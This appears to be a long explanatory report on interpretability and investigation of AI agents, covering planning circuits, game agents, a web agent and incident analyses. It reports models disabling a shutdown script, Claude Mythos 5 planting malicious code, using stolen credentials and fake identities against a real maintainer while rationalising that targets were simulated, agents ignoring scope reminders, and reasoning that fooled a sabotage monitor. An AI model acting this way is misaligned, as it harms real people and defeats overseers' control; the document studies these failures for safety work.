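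Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the transcoder missed the others or the model sometimes doesn't plan. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. These limits matter more to a developer who needs to explain the edit at step 41 than to a scientist who can choose examples with clearer graphs.

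### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Research groups at several organisations have replicated circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. The rhyming result has been harder to reproduce in other models.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the text before it. They tested five Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". By the end of this prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model already had active "accountant" features, which led it to choose "an" over "a". Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. In weaker models that had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected the error. When writing couplets, the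 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead to it.

Size is only part of the explanation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could read rhyme information at the newline in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models once the models were large enough. Yet *What's the plan?* (2026) found that intervening at the newline changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size.

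*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result, covering four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions worked only at the end of the prompt, right next to the word they were meant to change. At the newline, their effect was strong but short-lived. In 703 of 720 samples from one test, the injected word became the first word of the new line, but the rhyme six words later stayed the same. In case the features were the wrong ones, Jacopin also copied all the newline's activations, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies rather than a refutation.

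Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found that the circuit differs from prompt to prompt, even within one model and one task. I expect the same to hold for agents' decisions, though nobody has shown it. A correct graph of the computation behind one test edit might therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### Telling a goal from a habit

One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases resembles the question about the test edit. Other researchers had trained a model to have a hidden goal. Its training data described quirks that graders supposedly reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and further training rewarded the model for some of these quirks but not others. The model then also showed the unrewarded quirks, which suggested a general aim of pleasing graders.

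Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these supposed preferences. It was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. When asked for a one-line poem, the model tended to add a second poem about the task, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. Suppressing the feature and several related ones cut the probability of a second poem from about 48% to 12%.

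The model also named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. It had been directly trained to recommend chocolate, and the graph for this answer looked different. Features that are active in ordinary recipes contributed most, while features about graders contributed only weakly. Suppressing the grader features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal had some influence, but the model had mostly learned a habit. In principle, the same comparison could distinguish an agent that edits tests to please a grader from one that does it out of habit. The researchers had an advantage, though, because they knew about the planted goal before they started.

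### What the graphs leave out

The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. A later extension of the method accounts for some of what was missing. The gap matters for agents because they often choose an item from a list, such as a file to open or a button to click.

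Error nodes are a problem when the text is unusual. In a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the computation couldn't be traced past them. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a missing warning may be what explains a bad action. The researchers predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

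Each graph explains one token. The developer could trace "Monday" at step 41, but the decision to open the test file came earlier, and the agent may have settled on it over hundreds of tokens.

### What has worked in small game-playing agents

Researchers have got further with small networks that play games. The board contains the whole situation, and researchers can check whether a plan they think they have found in the network matches the moves it then makes.

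*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By raising the activations at another place in the grid, they could often send the mouse there without retraining the network or moving the cheese. Their control was only partial because the network still tended to head for the corner.

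Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes on an agent's activations to read, for each square, which direction the agent would step onto it from and which direction it would push a box off it. Together these readings formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent often followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues, also studying a Sokoban agent, could predict moves about 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level. Pacing gave it more time to compute before committing itself.

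The chess program Leela contains a network that can choose a move in one forward pass, without trying out continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues patched the network's activations one square at a time. In some positions, the activations on squares involved in its later moves were unusually important to its choice of current move. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. These results are evidence that the network takes later moves into account, rather than only matching the current position to a familiar pattern.

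The computation is harder to follow in VPT, a Minecraft-playing network of 250 million parameters that learned from 70,000 hours of video. VPT takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe but can look back at only about six seconds of play. With no memory at all, it barely managed to chop one log. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that VPT's attention went mainly to the last few frames and to occasional earlier ones, such as the moment it finished a tool. Jucys and colleagues suspect that VPT uses these earlier frames to track which part of the task it has reached.

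They then set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, at every frame of a 15-second recording. This had a meaningful effect only when the agent was already uncertain whether to attack.

Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT recognised trees by superficial cues, and tested this by changing the environment instead of the network. They fixed a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. Allowing attacks only when the agent was at least 99% certain prevented this, but didn't correct the mistaken perception. It also left the agent stuck while trying to dig through grass, so it could no longer complete its task.

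### A web agent that invents buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* applies several of these methods to a language-model agent on live websites. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that is small and old by current standards. At each step it received a list of the actions available on the page and was told to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". That action was not on the list, and the agent should have clicked "Shop".

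A first clue came from the logit lens, which showed that in valid steps the model's predictions settled in the later layers on words from the page. In failed steps, they settled on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often after passing through the Chinese word for "search". In those steps, the model seemed to choose a sensible strategy for websites in general and then name the button that the strategy required.

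The researchers next looked for the components responsible for the errors. On steps where the agent had acted correctly, they amplified the output of each MLP tenfold and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. The resulting errors were unlike the agent's own. One edit turned a valid label into "VAR" followed by a 1 and a string of zeros, while the agent's own errors were well-formed names for plausible buttons. The researchers then adjusted components in groups. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24, and it corrected 8.9% of the errors.

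Patching the prompt was a little more informative. In cases where the model had written "Search", adding noise to the list of actions reduced the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67, so the list contributed to the error. Restoring the original activations at layer 27 recovered up to 0.36 of the probability, but that is the last layer, where the decision is nearly complete. The result doesn't show which property of the list misled the model.

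A probe predicted errors much better. It read layer 18 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model was already committed to the error. But the probe might instead have detected pages where errors are likely, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had committed to one.

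They therefore pushed the activations along the direction a probe had learned. The most effective probe read layer 17 later, just as the model began to name the page element.

| Change to the model | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Best edit to attention heads and MLPs | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Tripling the heads in layer 27 as well | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Push along the probe's direction, strength 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
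| The same push, strength 80 | 0% | 96.9% |
| Strength 40, with the actions in a numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The third row shows that the direction influences the agent's choice. The last row shows that it doesn't represent only the error. For that row, the researchers kept the same websites and tasks and only replaced a list in a data format called JSON with a numbered list. The percentages appear to be based on about 41 errors in the original format and 31 in the new one, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

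A pretrained sparse autoencoder didn't help interpret the direction. The features that best separated errors from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to either. The researchers suspect that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text has few features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal.

### Three assumptions that long runs break

Aghzal and colleagues trace these difficulties to assumptions that hold for short, fixed prompts. One is that a few components and a few places in the text cause a behaviour. In the web agent, no small group of components accounted for the errors, and the relevant text varied. Noise in the list of actions changed the agent's choice when the list was its only source for the element. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history.

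Patching also assumes a stable baseline. It compares two runs that differ in one respect, but an agent's runs soon diverge, as they did when Aghzal and colleagues removed the web agent's first action. The removal also often failed to produce an error to compare with, because the agent invented an action only 38% of the time and otherwise picked another valid one. An investigator can avoid some of this by freezing the context at one step and editing a sentence in it, as in the example of the rule about test files. This explains the agent's decision at that step, but not how the run got there.

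The remaining assumption is that the system is closed, meaning that everything relevant happens inside the model. A web agent might perform identical computations before and after a website is updated but succeed only before the update, and its activations would not explain the difference. This is a serious problem for explaining outcomes, but less serious for explaining choices, because once the context is fixed, the probabilities of the agent's next action depend only on the model.

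### Answers to objections

Aghzal and colleagues argue that designing experiments more carefully would not be enough to make existing tools work on agents, because when many components share responsibility, the number of combinations to test soon becomes unmanageable. They agree that the tools give partial insights, as their own patching and probes did. Their evidence supports their argument for the methods they tried, but it comes from one model and one kind of task. They acknowledge that other methods might reveal more, and they did not build attribution graphs, for instance.

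The researchers argue that testing how agents behave is not enough, because tests can miss rare failures and can't explain them in terms of the model's computation. If they knew which mechanisms commit an agent to a plan, they could monitor those mechanisms and step in before it acts. Their results weaken this argument somewhat, because the probe predicted many errors, and applying its direction corrected most of them, without anyone knowing the mechanism. A better argument for finding the mechanism is that the method did not carry over fully to a numbered list.

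The last objection is that developers can simply train the failures away. Aghzal and colleagues expect better training to reduce them, but warn that it can change a model in ways that tests don't catch. They cite work in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations. Knowing the mechanism might also let developers train only the components responsible. But the researchers found no small set of components to train in the web agent, so this advantage remains hypothetical for the failure they studied.

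## How is one troubling run investigated from start to finish?

When an agent does something alarming, investigators test competing explanations by re-running the agent under changed conditions, because nobody can yet trace the whole computation behind a long run.

### A model that would not shut down

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models had disabled a script that was about to shut down their computer. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. They had been instructed to allow it, but some rewrote the script and carried on.

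The alarming explanation is self-preservation, meaning the models acted to keep themselves running. A more mundane one is that their two instructions conflicted, since a computer that has shut down can't finish the problems. A model with no interest in its own survival might still have put the problems first.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, which was mostly about completing the task. Then they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. After this change, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown altogether.

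The shutdown was just as final under the new wording, so a model trying to avoid shutdown had as much reason to resist as before. Confusion over the instructions is therefore the better explanation for these models' behavior in this test. A weak preference for staying on could still have contributed, if a clear order was enough to override it. But Palisade later found that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly told not to interfere with it.

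### Anthropic withdraws an explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic gave a similarly mild explanation of the break-ins during its security exercises, saying that Claude had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. The company withdrew that claim on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In the exercises, each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that the models could or couldn't touch.

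Claude Mythos 5's run was the most serious. The model reached the real internet at about its 30th action and soon decided to publish a malicious software package in a public repository. It succeeded after trying for more than 1,300 actions. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

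Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake. If it truly believed it was in a simulation, better evidence should have corrected the belief and changed its actions. If it knew the truth and was writing a pretext, its activations or its answers to indirect questions might reveal this. It might also have reasoned with a bias, accepting whatever interpretation let it continue, in which case a copy with no task to finish should interpret the same evidence differently. Or it might have been indifferent, in which case changing its view of the internet would not change its actions.

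### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it indicated a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results indicated a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement only three times, about 1% of its actions. For 72% of its actions it described the result as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address the question.

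So the model could recognise the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies a question that nobody had asked the agent. But even when the agent took a position, it judged the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

A better defence of the agent is that it knew something the copies didn't, namely that its instructions ruled out internet access. That was a good reason to begin with a strong belief in a simulation. How quickly the belief should have weakened depends on the evidence:

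odds after = odds before × P(evidence | simulated) / P(evidence | real)

Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of realism was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs would reduce the probability of a simulation to 29%, and ten would reduce it to 0.2%. The instructions could therefore excuse the agent's first few misreadings, but hardly a run of well over a thousand actions.

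If an agent supposes that the simulation is good enough to produce every sign of realism, each ratio is 1 and no evidence can change its estimate. Mythos 5 came close to supposing this. After finding many real domains, it wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and when the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors. But such a simulation would have required somebody to copy much of the internet for one exercise, which should have seemed unlikely from the start.

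At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that the repository's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable. Continuing to doubt that the internet was simulated would then have required it to give up its plan, but it concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

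The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share was about 15%, even though evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating. It fell to nearly zero after the agent's context was first compacted into a summary, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. The answers may therefore have depended as much on what the summaries happened to keep as on what the agent had discovered.

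Sometimes the agent admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted there was no risk. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. The two answers can't both be honest reports of a fixed belief. They could both be sincere if the model works out a new answer each time someone asks, and nothing in these conversations rules that out.

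### Changing what the agent saw

Anthropic tested whether the stated belief affected the actions by resampling the run from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They edited or inserted a tool result so that it pointed more clearly to the real internet or to a simulation, then let the agent continue for five turns.

At action 67, the agent wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs when it saw evidence of realism, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox (the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in) in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one continuation it wrote "or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

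This is a serious problem for the honest-mistake explanation, because actions that depend on a belief should change with it. But the belief may not have changed. When the researchers later asked the agent whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases after evidence of realism and 10% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The edits may mostly have made the agent mention a possibility it still thought remote.

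A more direct edit distinguishes between the explanations better. The researchers added one line to a tool result to tell the agent that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The agent then never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Complete indifference doesn't fit this result, because the agent did respond to the fact that its target was real. A simple mistake fits better, but it doesn't easily explain why the agent had already dismissed many strong signs. Biased reasoning explains both the response and the earlier dismissals. The agent could keep going while the evidence left room for a convenient interpretation, and the blunt statement left very little room for one.

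### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already been continuing. In replays, the researchers inserted a user message near the points where it took harmful actions, reminding it that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the agent never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

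Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. An instruction can lose much of its influence on the agent within a few turns, even while it is still in the context. In the delivery-date example, by contrast, compaction may have removed the instruction from the context.

How to interpret the 40% figure depends on where the turns after the reminder came from. If they came from the original recording, the agent saw a history in which it had received an order and ignored it three times. Most agents would have stopped at once after such a reminder and never reached that situation. In that case, the experiment shows how hard it is to stop an agent that has already ignored a reminder, so it can't tell us whether six in ten agents would be attacking again three turns after receiving one.

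### Weak signals from the activations

None of this settles whether Mythos 5 privately represented the internet as real while calling it simulated. Anthropic used two methods to look for signs that it did. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in sentences. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation preceding a given word.

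When the agent wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the T-lens found raised signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The written reasoning there contained no such hedging. The NLAs described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the agent had explicitly called it simulated. For example, the agent wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

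These readings are weak evidence of hidden doubt, because a difference of 3.4 percentage points is small and "real" is ambiguous. An NLA might produce "real" for a payment page because the page has loaded and works, without representing any view about whether somebody built it for the exercise. It would help to know how often the same NLA produces "real" when an agent is in a simulation.

The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), repeated NLA readings indicated rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

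Anthropic considers the signals inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it concludes overall that the model showed biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. The evidence for this diagnosis is good, but the pretext explanation remains possible.

### Two models that made different mistakes

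In the other incidents, the same tests had different effects. One involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. After 24 hours, the exercise's software shut down the model's assigned target, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether that internet was real, before wrongly deciding that it was a sealed replica.

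There was reason for doubt, because some security certificates were genuine but some replies seemed to arrive too fast. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence indicated a real system, whereas the agent had judged that 31% did. When the researchers replayed the testing period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When asked about bias afterwards, it acknowledged at least some in every answer and also changed its conclusion about the internet in 28% of them.

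The agent broke into an outside system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the recorded run alone is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard. If each further ten actions gave the model another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But whatever kept it going in one stretch may also have kept it going in the next, in which case it might not have stopped at all. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

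Replacing the real company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate at which the model backed off to zero, so the evidence of a real victim mattered. The researchers also tried prefills, which put words into the start of the model's reasoning. The model always backed off after a prefill stating that the target was real, and never after one stating that the internet was simulated. A neutral prefill raised the rate to 14%, so some of the increase came from the interruption itself.

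Once this model's reasoning said that the target was real, the model acted accordingly, but it had trouble reaching that conclusion by itself. The prefill experiment doesn't show how often the model would write such a sentence on its own, and the original 5.5% suggests it rarely would.

The model also seems to have kept going partly because it had no way to give up. When the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, in every replay it used the command within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort a task it had accidentally made impossible, but another configuration error prevented it. It too then broke into an outside party's system.

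Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. While looking for a fictional company, it found a real one with almost the same name, and it wrote openly that the website and its users were real. In follow-up questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. It usually said that the organisers had probably arranged for a real company to take part. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none.

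That question rather invites the concession, so it says little about what the model thought during the attack. Changing the transcript was more informative:

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, scan the site or get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
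| A note to the agent that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Each row's percentages appear to come from about 48 samples, so the difference between the first two rows could be chance. The effect of the two prohibitions is much too large to be chance. More evidence that the company was real had no effect, as expected if the model already believed it was. Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission, and in replays it questioned that assumption only 1.5% of the time.

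### Another Mythos 5 run, this time with a human target

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

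AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in August it said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent think that nothing within the permitted scope could solve the exercise, which may have encouraged the behaviour. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

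On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of why it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of both analyses, reports that Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as the package incident. Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task in that run because it tried permitted methods first. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

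*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's analysis. The researchers started from the point in the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, compacted the agent's context into a summary, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the agent continue, while another program made up the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

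After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

In the package incident, one blunt line was enough to stop the agent from taking its original route. Position may explain the difference, since that line was in the latest tool result, while AISI's edits were spread through a long summary of work already under way. That would fit the momentum effect, but the experiments differ in other ways and nobody has tested this directly.

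Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. But the result depends on which question the models are asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A model that shows a gap like this may not have considered the harm until it was asked about it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Failing to consider the harm would be negligence, which calls for a different remedy than deliberate deception.

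### Bad arguments that all point one way

To separate bias from carelessness, Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. But human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the ratio in the formula for updating odds is about 1, and the file shouldn't have changed the agent's view.

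Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain these arguments. Every invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", most likely driven by a tendency to complete its tasks.

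The argument is persuasive, though the one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so a weak argument for that conclusion was less likely to seem clearly wrong. The invalid arguments also came mainly from answers to questions. The researchers found similar ones in the chains of thought behind those answers, but describe that analysis as preliminary. Still, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its task went on, without evidence to justify the change. Anthropic had found the same drift in the package incident by different means.

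### Why did newer models behave better?

Both organisations also built simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. In Anthropic's exercises, a model counted as misbehaving if it took any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios, and the figures here count only attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

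| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because its test counts more kinds of action and uses an automated auditor that tries to provoke them. Mythos 5 does worst on both tests, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, does far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

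Suspecting a simulation and suspecting an alignment test can have opposite effects on a model's behavior. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may decide that an attack harms nobody. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after expressing the correct belief that the environment was a simulation. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested has a reason to refuse, whatever it would do elsewhere.

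Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered this second possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often. The newer models' improvement could therefore come from better detection of tests, better alignment or both. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it is unclear how it would treat results it thought genuine.

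Anthropic has some evidence from outside these artificial exercises. It had newer models take over the recorded Mythos 5 run at action 67. Opus 5 declined to proceed on the next turn every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. The tool results in that recording came from the real internet, so the run looked less like a test. But the recording contained another model's reasoning, and the test lasted only one turn. Opus 5 almost always proceeded when it was given the internal research model's recording instead.

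cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures that strengthen AISI's doubt. In Anthropic's audits, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. However, cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without this, the figures show that the problem is common but not how much of the improvement it explains. For now, AISI's caution seems right.

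### Which evidence the conclusions rest on

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is also due to examine the incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a separate document, Anthropic's August risk report, and is based only on that report.

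Anthropic's investigators rank the chain of thought and follow-up answers above their other methods, but the July claim came from reading the chain of thought. The case against it came mainly from comparing evidence in and out of context, and from comparing runs that differed in one edit. The investigators give such comparisons a special status within their ranking. They relied heavily on language models to classify results, and a classifier that is too strict or too lenient should distort both sides of a comparison in much the same way.

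The comparisons are also limited because each resampled run inherits the agent's earlier misbehaviour and may simply continue it. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and more resampling wouldn't settle that. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, relied on reasoning and answers from the models they were investigating, with no clear way to verify either. They add that they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

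The chain of thought can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 package run to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half.

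## Can an agent be steered by changing its activations?

In replays of the package incident, a reminder about scope soon lost much of its influence on Mythos 5, and compaction can remove an instruction. Activation steering adds a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs, so it doesn't rely on written instructions. The parameters stay the same, so a developer can switch the steering on or off at any token.

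### Adding and removing a direction

To build a steering vector, the developer in the delivery-date example would collect two sets of moments from past runs, one just before the agent edited a test and one just before it tried another repair. Software averages the activations in each set, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to a length of 1:

v = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

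Here m₁ is the average before test edits and m₂ is the average before repairs. The projection h·v measures how far an activation h points along v. The developer can change the projection by adding a multiple of v, or set it to zero by removing the component along v:

h′ = h + αv

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5. Removing the component along v means subtracting 2v from h, which gives (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.

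The developer wants fewer test edits, so α should be negative. But with α = −3, the projection falls from 2 to −1, overshooting zero. Removing the direction always sets the projection to zero, but zero may not be normal either. If the projection is usually about 2 when the agent is repairing code, removal puts the model in a state it rarely reaches on its own.

Like a probe, v can reflect any other difference between the two sets, such as the length of the run. Closely matched examples reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a vector made from just two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

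### Choosing the layer, strength and moment

Steering more layers can make a model's output worse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that steering all 64 layers of a model made it write incoherent text. The paper then scored the direction at each layer by how well it distinguished evaluation from ordinary use, and used the scores to choose which layers to steer.

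The strength α is usually a compromise between steering effect and fluency. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) steered models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that answers to multiple-choice questions shifted steadily as α increased. But they warn that too strong a push can make a model lose fluency, so they capped α. Anthropic adjusted the strength for Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error and discarded garbled transcripts. Conversations with many turns needed a weaker push, which is a bad sign for steering agents over long runs.

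Anthropic steered at every token, including those the model was only reading. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered once, at the last token of the prompt, to change which tool the model called next. Steering once disturbs the model less, but it can only influence a choice the model makes soon afterwards.

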